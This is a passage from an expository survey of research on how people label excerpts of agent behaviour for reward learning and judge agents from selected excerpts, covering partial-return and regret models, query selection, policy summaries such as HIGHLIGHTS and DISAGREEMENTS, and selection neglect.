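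Researchers can add mistakes to the program's answers. Metcalf and colleagues used six labelling strategies with different kinds and amounts of noise, and Ni and colleagues found that 10% wrong labels sharply reduced success. But these mistakes follow a formula the researchers wrote, while a person's mistakes may depend on where the excerpt was cut. A program can also fail where a person wouldn't. If the true reward is a fixed penalty per step, the program scores all excerpts of the same length equally, even if one shows the robot approaching its goal and another shows it going in circles.

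Automated judges of text make mistakes, but the ones in these experiments read complete responses. Lightman and colleagues' simulated evaluator was a reward model, so their estimate of 2.6 can't account for errors that the evaluator shared with the smaller models.

The few comparisons between human and simulated labels gave mixed results. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except in one task where they were better. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers suggest that this may be due to errors, inconsistency between contractors, and uneven working hours, which could have concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations.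 If so, the contractors' schedules unintentionally affected which excerpts were labeled.

Hu and colleagues provided 100 human labels themselves for a single task, the running cheetah, and QPA still beat PEBBLE. The program that simulated human labels rewarded only speed, so it rated an excerpt of the cheetah sliding forward on its back above one of it standing still, whereas people would normally reject the slide. The policy trained on the program's labels sometimes rolled over, while the one trained on human labels moved more naturally.

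## Experiments on how people label an excerpt cut from a longer run

Unlike a simulated evaluator, a person who watches the parcel robot roll towards a kerb may consider how it got there and where it will probably end up. Researchers have proposed different models of how people treat the parts of the run they don't see, and have tested these models on labels from people who had learned the true reward.

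### Partial return and regret

The Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used is also called the *partial-return model*, because only the reward inside each excerpt counts. In shorter notation:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \mathrm{logistic}\big(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward inside excerpt $\sigma$, and $\mathrm{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose the *regret model* instead, in which a person judges how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part in the task, the formulas are

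$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^2) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. Regret is zero if every action in the excerpt was the best one available.

Suppose the parcel robot stands in a row of squares, five steps from a customer's door. It gains 50 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point for each step, except that it loses no points for stepping onto the one smooth square, which is seven steps from the door.

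| Excerpt | Reward inside | Value of start | Value of end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the door | −2 | 45 | 47 | 0 |
| Two steps away, onto the smooth square | −1 | 45 | 43 | 3 |

The partial-return model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the robot that walks away from the door. The regret model predicts a 95% chance that they prefer the one that approaches it. Their predictions differ here only because the excerpts stop early, and would agree if both excerpts began at the same square and continued until the robot arrived.

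An excerpt also shows only one of an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. A person who always prefers the higher total ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 11, although the gamble would then be worth taking. A person who judges the decision would prefer the safe option when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, whether or not the robot won. For tasks with random outcomes, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the steps, where $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state and action values under the best policy, so that regret doesn't count the luck in each outcome.

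### Labels from people who knew the reward

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants learned the rewards as sums of money and drove a delivery van around practice maps. On the final map, a 10-by-10 grid, a step cost 1 on road and 2 on brick. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the run. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step excerpts.

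The researchers discarded data from 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and from 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 labels from 50 people. A collision counts heavily against an excerpt under both models, so the filter does not obviously favour either. But the results describe only the third of the participants who understood the task best.

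To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at pairs of excerpts with the same difference in reward inside the excerpts. People still tended to choose the excerpt in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The values of the start and end states therefore had an effect on the labels that the reward inside the excerpts doesn't explain.

The regret model also predicted the labels better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The gap is modest, and its size depends partly on which pairs were used, since Knox and colleagues deliberately included many on which the two models disagree.

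A more flexible model, with separate weights for the three quantities, reached a loss of 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward inside the excerpt, the end state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the start state's value −0.53. In the regret model, these two weights are 1 and −1, so people adjusted for the starting point only about half as much as that model predicts. The parcel example uses a similar scale of rewards, so these weights can be applied to it. Suppose the robot walks straight towards the door in two excerpts, starting 15 steps away in one and 5 in the other. Both are faultless, but people with these weights would prefer the one that starts nearer the door about 80% of the time.

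### Why equal-length excerpts hide the cost of a step

Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 labels, fitted rewards to them, and computed the best policy for each fitted reward. On a scale where a uniformly random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the partial-return model to −12.7. They then collected a second set of labels to help the partial-return model.

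The cause of the failure is a constant that the labels could not reveal. If every step's reward rises by $c$, the total for an excerpt of $n$ steps rises by $cn$. When both excerpts have $n$ steps, the difference between their totals stays the same:

$$\big[R(\sigma^1) + cn\big] - \big[R(\sigma^2) + cn\big] = R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)$$

Both excerpts in every pair then have the same number of steps, so the weight on that number can take any value. In the parcel example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it from −1 to +1. The partial-return model still predicts the same labels, but the best policy is now to wander forever without reaching the door. Under the regret model, the same change makes walking to the door a mistake. This changes the predicted labels, so people's answers can rule out the changed reward.

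The second stage added two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, one excerpt reached the end of a run and the other didn't. To make the second kind, the researchers took excerpts that ended with an arrival or a collision, dropped the first one or two steps, and filled the gap at the end with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. They paired each altered excerpt with its original. The two contained different numbers of real steps, so a person's choice between them gave information about whether a step has a negative or positive reward. With both stages combined, the partial-return model also led to near-optimal policies. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7.

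This repair assumes that people assign zero value to the time after a run ends. Knox and colleagues are unsure that people always do, because finishing one task may free the agent to start another. With smaller training sets of roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model still reached near-optimal policies more often.

### Changing how people answer

Developers can also try to make people's labels fit the preference model that the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the van task. They showed people each excerpt's total reward or regret, taught people to calculate it themselves, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which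 path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

The table shows how often the targeted model, with no allowance for noise, predicted people's choices.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Teach people to calculate it | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
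| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Teach it on one task, collect labels on another | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| Teach it on one task, collect labels on another | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| Change the question | Regret | 70% | 69% |

Showing the quantity had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it establishes only that people can be influenced. The other interventions are practical. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In all four control groups, regret already predicted the labels better than partial return did, which left regret less room for improvement.

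Learning to calculate regret on one task did not make people's labels on another task fit the regret model any better. These people reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue. People found regret harder to calculate but agreed with it more. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who learned regret and then labelled the second task rated their agreement with the rule at 6.6, while people taught partial return rated theirs at 4.8.

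Training also made people less likely to answer "can't tell". In the single-task training experiment, the control group gave that answer for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 after training in regret and 3 after training in partial return. The researchers discarded these answers.

The first experiment had 39 to 43 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10. Each person supplied about 50 labels, but the significance tests treat every label as an independent observation, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

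People trained in partial return gave labels that fitted the partial-return model much better than the control group's did, but rewards learned from those labels under that model led to near-optimal policies less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had built these excerpts from random actions, which did not ensure that the set included the early endings that reveal the penalty for a step. Adding 50 pairs with such endings, labelled by a program, improved the results.

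The differences between the models mostly disappear when people compare complete chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their interventions to be more useful for language models that carry out longer tasks.

### Excerpts that people can't tell apart

People also make mistakes when two excerpts are about equally good. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated walking and running robots, with 60 pairs for each size of gap in true reward between the two clips. The smaller the gap, the less often their labels matched the true reward. The researchers labelled the clips themselves and knew the tasks well, so contractors might do worse.

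The Bradley-Terry model allows for some errors of this kind, but during query selection such pairs may take the place of clearer ones. Mu and colleagues prove, using an approximation, that ensemble disagreement favours pairs with similar total rewards if the reward models' errors are equally large for every excerpt. Suppose the models' estimates of the difference in reward vary by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, their predicted probabilities that an evaluator prefers the first excerpt range from 27% to 73%. If it is 4, they range only from 95% to 99%. The same uncertainty about reward therefore produces much more disagreement when the excerpts are equally good. In practice, the errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar behaviour, which can outweigh this effect.

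S-EPOA first trains an agent, without any reward, to perform distinct behaviours called skills. It then selects pairs of clips that come from skills with different estimated returns and on which the reward models disagree. The researchers tested it with a program that answers at random when the two runs' total rewards differ by less than 30% of the recent average. The program could distinguish 48% of S-EPOA's pairs in a cheetah-running task, against 33% of pairs selected by disagreement alone. In a four-legged walking task, the shares were 38% and 36%. However, the program compares whole runs, while a person sees only the clips, which can look identical even if their runs differ greatly. A small check with human labels supports the method more directly, because people's answers matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's pairs than for those of three other methods.

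### Comparing groups of excerpts

Another approach gives evaluators more context. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges all the recorded behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones next to each other. The evaluator helps decide which clips are compared by picking two groups and moving or removing any clips that don't belong, then chooses the better group. The program turns this choice into as many labelled pairs as there are clips in the larger group.

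In a study with ten people, an interface for comparing groups of clips produced 86.7% more labelled pairs than ordinary pairwise comparison. One answer creates several pairs, so people didn't necessarily make 86.7% more judgments. If a group wins because most of its clips are better, its worst clip also gets a winning label. Ten participants are too few for firm conclusions about how well people choose groups or how accurate the resulting labels are.

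Kompatscher and colleagues also simulated evaluators in six tasks. Letting the evaluator select groups interactively raised the policies' average normalised reward by 69% over pairwise comparison, but it also supplied more labelled pairs (690 against 400 on average). With equal numbers of pairs, its advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078), and groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than single pairs. Any remaining benefit therefore seems to come from the evaluator's freedom to choose. However, the simulated evaluator chose groups by their true average reward, which a real person can only estimate by eye. The interface shows an excerpt's alternatives but not what happened before or after it.

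### Moving a cut by a few steps

Suppose the parcel robot is ten steps from a door when, at step 4, it turns onto an icy slope. It can't stop, so it slides through steps 5 and 6 and falls into a canal at step 7, which gives a reward of −50 and ends the run. An evaluator compares three-step excerpts of this run with a three-step excerpt of the robot walking normally towards the door. The walking excerpt has a reward of −3 and no regret.

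| Excerpt | Reward inside | Regret | Label if people add up reward | Label if people judge by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 4–6: turn and slide | −3 | 93 | Tie | Loses |
| Steps 5–7: slide and fall | −52 | 0 | Tie becomes a loss | Loss becomes a tie |

Moving the cut by one step changes the label under both models, in opposite directions. People's labels seem to fall between the two models' predictions. With the weights fitted to Knox and colleagues' participants, both excerpts would lose clearly, because people only partly allow for a bad start. But those participants could see the whole map. If a clip doesn't show that the slope is icy or leads to a canal, steps 4–6 may look like ordinary walking to anyone.

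Smaller changes occur even when nothing goes wrong. With the same weights, if two excerpts come from one faultless run and the second starts two steps closer to the door, people would prefer the second about 57% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the fitted weights, not measured from people's labels.

The changed labels alter the learned reward because a learner that assumes partial return attributes every label to the rewards inside the excerpt. If people mark down steps 4–6, it will penalise turning onto the slope or sliding, although the true reward for those steps is the same as for ordinary walking. The penalty is useful here, but a robot trained elsewhere on the same reward model might avoid a slope even if it has a railing at the bottom. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Knox and others of the general case, in which a partial-return learner given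 regret-based labels learns how much worse each action is than the best one. That difference depends on the surroundings.

If the labels instead cover only steps 5–7 and people judge purely by regret, the learned reward has no penalty for falling into the canal. An excerpt of steps 4–7 avoids both problems because it includes the decision and its result, so people would prefer the alternative under either model. HIGHLIGHTS keeps ten steps after each state it selects, so it would include both the decision and its result if it selected the turn.

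## Experiments on how people judge an agent from selected excerpts

A manager who decides whether to deploy a parcel robot after seeing a few excerpts of its behavior has to infer how it behaves in situations the excerpts don't show. Researchers have tested how well people do this, using simulated agents whose true performance they can measure. The first studies appeared between 2018 and 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 extends them to policies that have just changed and to written summaries.

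### Picking the better agent

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The researchers summarised each agent in three ways, always with five excerpts and the score hidden. One summary used HIGHLIGHTS, one used random excerpts, and one used the opening excerpts, which a viewer would see by watching from the start until time ran out. Forty people recruited on Mechanical Turk compared every pair of agents under each method and chose which agent should play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

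People chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random excerpts (odds ratio 2.38) or opening excerpts (odds ratio 12.09). The odds are the chance of a correct choice divided by the chance of a wrong one. If people were right 60% of the time with random excerpts, for example, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than opening excerpts for every pair of agents, but significantly better than random excerpts only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were too similar for any summary to distinguish, while the best and worst were different enough for random excerpts to show which was better.

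Opening excerpts misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants often described the best agent as reckless, and one expected its game to end first because of its risky turns. The researchers suspect that it took more risks early in the game. The agent had also learned to eat the pellets that let it chase the ghosts. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this skill, as did some of the random excerpts, but the opening excerpts did not.

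In a second experiment with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random excerpts (odds ratio 3.06), and so did its diversity variant (5.15). The variant was significantly better than ordinary HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants who chose correctly between those two often mentioned an excerpt in which ghosts caught the weaker one. If the summary had shown the better one being caught, the same reasoning could have misled them.

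HIGHLIGHTS does not have an advantage in every environment. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared it with excerpts sampled according to how often situations arise. Participants had to identify an agent's top priority, such as whether a car preferred speed or the right-hand lane. In Pac-Man, with 159 participants across four groups, people identified the agents' priorities more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.002). In a motorway simulator, with 127 participants, there was no significant difference. The researchers suspect this is because the motorway gives agents fewer ways to behave differently.

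Some participants instead saw still images with bar charts, which showed how much each part of the reward contributed to the agent's Q-values at that moment. The charts improved accuracy in both environments. With the charts, the method of choosing moments made no significant overall difference. But the charts display the agent's own estimates, so they repeat any errors or omissions in those estimates.

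### Trust and taking control

People may also have to decide whether to trust a single agent and when to take over from it. Huang and colleagues first tested this with Pong. They built small sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one kind of error. In one set, the policy moved the paddle the wrong way. Another set left out a critical state, and two others included a state that was not critical. A fifth set was correct, and a sixth group saw no states and only read that the policy won 95% of the time. The study had 72 participants, so about 12 in each group.

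Compared with the correct set, the set with the wrong action significantly lowered participants' trust, their willingness to deploy the policy and their belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001 for each). The set with the missing state lowered none of these significantly, even though it suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above. People who saw sets with missing or unnecessary states tended to take control more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is simple enough for people to give a policy the benefit of the doubt. With 12 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

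Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in a critical state, even though they had watched the policy handle a similar state well.

The second study had 60 participants and used two trained driving policies. One crashed about once in 700 steps and the other once in 640, but the worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations. Each participant saw both policies through ten critical states, random states or a continuous one-minute recording.

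| What participants saw | Ratings of the two policies | Decisions to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Tended to favour the better policy, not significant | Significantly more often from the worse policy (p = 0.001) |
| Random states | About the same for both | No significant difference |
| One-minute recording | Favoured the better policy less consistently | No significant difference |

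The similar ratings after random states don't prove that people saw no difference between the policies, since each group had only about 20 people. The result for taking control is stronger, because it depends on what people would do in particular situations. The critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust, but it could be harmful if people then fail to take control from the worse policy when they should.

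### Recognising strengths and weaknesses

An overall rating doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore asked people where an agent was weak. They used the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. They built three agents:

- The *optimised* agent reached level 4.6 on average.
- The *high-vision* agent detected cars from too far away. It was so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2.0.
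- The *fear-water* agent had received an enormous penalty for falling into the river during training. It never crossed the river or got past level 1.

The researchers made summaries with 11 selection rules. Most used four excerpts of about five seconds. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each participant saw summaries from six of the rules, with the three agents side by side and described only as "players". Participants said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

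**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** To compare answers about regions of the game with the agents' records, the researchers turned both into probability distributions and computed

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the true distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the parcel robot spends half its time on pavements and half at crossings, but viewers believe it spends half at crossings and half in parks, the result is 0.5. The researchers used the same measure to check whether people ranked the three agents correctly.

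**Hellinger distance.** For the ratings of each agent on its own, they fitted one bell curve to people's answers and another to the agent's performance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance $H$ between two such curves is given by

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a curve's average and $\sigma$ its spread. It also runs from 0 to 1, but it mixes two kinds of error. If people's average rating is exactly right but their answers are spread twice as widely as the agent's results, the distance is still 0.32.

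The table gives Jensen-Shannon divergences for eight of the rules. Lower numbers mean that people's answers were closer to the agents' records.

| Excerpts shown | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water | Ranking by level | Ranking by need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima (favourable moments) | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima (difficult moments) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
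| Frequent situations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One excerpt of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No rule for choosing excerpts gave people an accurate picture of every agent. People who saw only favourable moments could tell fairly well where the optimised agent needed practice, but not where the high-vision agent did. When only difficult moments were shown, the optimised agent looked worse than it was, and all three agents seemed to fail about equally.

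Combining opposite extremes usually helped. When people saw only frequent situations, they ranked the agents correctly by level but badly by need for help, and when they saw only infrequent situations, they did the reverse. With an even mix of the two, they ranked the agents well on both. But people judged where the optimised agent needed practice much less accurately from maxima and minima together than from maxima alone.

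Showing people one excerpt of each kind worked poorly for several questions. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people. Half of those excerpts also showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty, which may have made the agents look less capable.

The high numbers for the fear-water agent are partly due to how the researchers defined a correct answer. They measured the need for practice by where an agent died. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and by their measure it needed no practice there. A participant who correctly noticed that it couldn't cross the river therefore moved the group's answer further from the one counted as correct. The Hellinger distance has a similar problem. The agent reached level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so its results never varied. Any varied set of ratings is almost as far from such results as the measure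 allows, which probably explains why this agent scored 0.98 or 0.99 under every rule.

### Comparing two policies in the same scene

When people see a separate summary of each agent, they may be comparing the scenes as well as the agents. Amitai and Amir tested their DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which shows what two agents do from the same starting point, against a version of HIGHLIGHTS. Their first experiment had 74 participants and three Frogger agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three comparisons, participants who saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

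Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive. The researchers attribute this to one excerpt in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs. With only five excerpts, one odd excerpt is a fifth of what viewers see of an agent. One group also saw both agents on screen together, while the other saw them in separate videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing disagreements from the effect of showing the agents together.

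The second experiment asked 45 participants which of two simulated cars showed more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance from other traffic. DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries in one of the two comparisons (p = 0.014), mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which made it look like a car trained to drive there. In the other comparison, DISAGREEMENTS summaries did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. Their excerpts happened to show a car on an empty stretch of road, where it drove fast and seemed less careful about distance than it was.

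The same approach can help people judge whether training has improved a policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed data from 280 participants. In each of five rounds, the participant watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid, and corrected actions they disagreed with. A program then proposed a new policy that best matched the corrections, and the participant decided whether to accept it. The researchers told participants in advance that updates could make the agent worse.

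Before deciding whether to accept each update, one group saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically. In that group, updates improved performance on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved average performance over 18 boards only 65% of the time.

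| Update | Correct decisions, same board shown | Correct decisions, contrasting board shown |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the policy, judged on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmed the policy, judged on all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

Both differences were significant. The corrected board was the best one for judging whether the policy had improved on that board, but it often didn't show that the policy had become worse elsewhere. People who saw contrasting boards also ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for automatic updates. The significance tests for accepting updates probably overstate the certainty, because they treated each decision as independent even though each participant made several.

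The contrasting board, the one with the largest difference, can give the wrong impression of whether an update helps overall. For example, if an update loses 1 point on each of 17 boards and gains 10 on the eighteenth, it is harmful on average, but the contrasting board shows only the gain.

A more serious limit for reward learning is that Solomon and colleagues used the true score to find the contrasting board. Developers who are still learning a reward don't have the true score. They could use the current reward model instead, but then the model's mistakes would affect the choice of scene, as happens when Q-values guide query selection.

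### Confidence and preference are poor guides

The evidence suggests that people often can't tell whether a summary has given them enough information, so they may not ask for more excerpts when they need them. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but didn't make them more confident than random excerpts did. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random excerpts overall, again with no difference in confidence. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. Amitai and Amir also found no significant difference in confidence, despite large differences in accuracy.

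People's ratings of a demonstration are also a poor guide to how well it helps them judge the agent. In Solomon and colleagues' study, satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between groups. People who saw the corrected board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but they missed more of the harmful updates.

The clearest gap between preference and accuracy comes from a comparison of video with text. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) had a language model describe an agent's behaviour from a written record of 50 runs, then compared the description with 20 video excerpts selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see well ahead, another could see only nearby squares, and a third acted at random.

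Of the 192 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. The researchers then gave each participant either text or video summaries and asked which of three short recordings showed the agent described. Text made no significant difference to accuracy for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), but people who read it were significantly more confident for the short-sighted agent.

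Some participants preferred the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model read only the agent's reward so far and descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons in the text were inferred. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also checked the text against videos and judged about 82% of its points correct. None accepted the statement that one agent frequently checked for walls. Text avoids having to choose a few excerpts for the viewer, but the language model still chooses which patterns to mention.

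In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) instead summarise teams of agents with diagrams of which tasks the agents complete and in what order. In their user studies, the diagrams and related explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the teams. A diagram covers a whole run, but the choice of run still matters. For predicting future behaviour, the researchers suggest simulating many runs and showing a typical diagram, such as the most frequent one, which would leave out rare failures.

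Greater confidence without greater accuracy also occurs when people check the work of agents that operate a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper, describes three user studies of this task. <br>

Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed small errors with large consequences when they used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps in detail. A new display, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

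### From judgments of agents to reward models

All these studies measure people's choices, ratings or decisions to take control. None of them fits a reward model to those judgments, and a rule for selecting excerpts that helps people judge an agent may not work for training a reward model.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated 159 clips of a simulated robot arm and 115 of a one-legged robot. The researchers fitted reward models to the ratings and used those models to train new agents. They made all the clips in the same way, from the stored training runs of one agent per task, so the results don't show how a different selection would have changed the reward models. Clips could last up to 200 steps, because the researchers found 50 too short to judge behaviour properly. Some runs ended early in failure, so a clip's length could hint at how well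 the agent had performed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted rewards to human labels. However, when they tested training and question wording on a single task, every group labelled pairs from the same set of 500, so they isolated the effect of the intervention but did not test the effect of selection.

*DAPPER* (2025) tested how the choice of pairs affects the labels by asking people to compare behaviours that differed to varying degrees. Above 0.4 on the paper's scale of difference, every participant could tell the behaviours apart, and above 0.3 every clear preference was correct. The researchers used these results to set thresholds for a program that replaced people as labellers in the later experiments.

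*CLARIFY* (2025), which studies how to select unambiguous pairs, used 100 human labels per run, with three runs for each method. The labelers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. The same was true in Hu and colleagues' test with the running cheetah.

Kompatscher and colleagues used their own interface to choose and compare groups of clips, then trained policies on the resulting reward models. With about 35 minutes of work and 601 labelled pairs, they trained a simulated cheetah to stand up. With another 34 minutes and 1,032 pairs, they trained a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. Neither task had a ready-made reward. These cases show that people who know what behaviour they want can choose excerpts that teach it. However, the researchers did not repeat these runs with another selection rule, and their comparison of rules used simulated evaluators.

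To test how the choice of excerpts affects learned reward models and the policies trained on them, researchers could show outside evaluators excerpts chosen from the same runs by different rules. They would then fit a reward model to each set of answers, train a policy on each model and compare the policies' true performance. None of these studies does all of this.

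## Experiments on whether people allow for evidence they were not shown

Anyone who judges an agent from excerpts has to allow for the ones they weren't shown. The studies with Pac-Man and Frogger can't measure exactly how well people do this, because no formula gives the right conclusion from five video clips. Economists and psychologists use simpler evidence, such as numbers or lettered balls, for which probability theory gives an exact answer. They find that many people treat selected evidence as if it were a random sample, an error known as *selection neglect*.

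### Averaging only the visible numbers

In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers but usually saw only some of them.

1. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150.
2. The participant sees one of them and guesses whether the average of all six is above or below 100.
3. The computer shows every other number that lies on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there are fewer than three, it adds random numbers from the other side to make three.
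4. The participant estimates the average and earns more for a closer estimate.

Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start, so they knew how the computer chose what to show.

In one task, the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The computer would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The correct estimate of the average of all six numbers is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110, while the four visible numbers average 130. The median participant answered 120.

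A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing number below 100 and a 130 in place of each one above. This gave them no information that the other participants couldn't work out, but their median answer was 110. Across all eight tasks, the answers of 80% of the control group fitted the correct method.

Enke measures neglect with a number $\chi$:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\chi)\, b_{\text{correct}} + \chi\, b_{\text{visible}}$$

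Here $b_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct estimate and $b_{\text{visible}}$ is the average of the visible numbers. A participant who reasons correctly has a $\chi$ of 0, and one who ignores the missing numbers has a $\chi$ of 1. The average $\chi$ was 0.49 among the 74 participants in the main version.

Few people consistently made half the correction. In three versions of the task with 224 participants in total, Enke looked for the value of $\chi$ that fitted most of each person's answers. About 60% of participants were at 0 or 1, including 51 who ignored the missing numbers completely. Many of the rest used no consistent method but still tended to err in the same direction.

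### Hints, feedback and simpler numbers

Most participants could do the calculation. When Enke asked directly for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Many people seem to go wrong because they never think about the missing numbers.

Another version of the experiment supports this explanation. The computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Each hidden number was still 100 on average, so if the visible four averaged 120, the correct estimate was 110. People neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before. Random excerpts can therefore mislead people too, if a small sample makes them forget what they already knew about similar agents.

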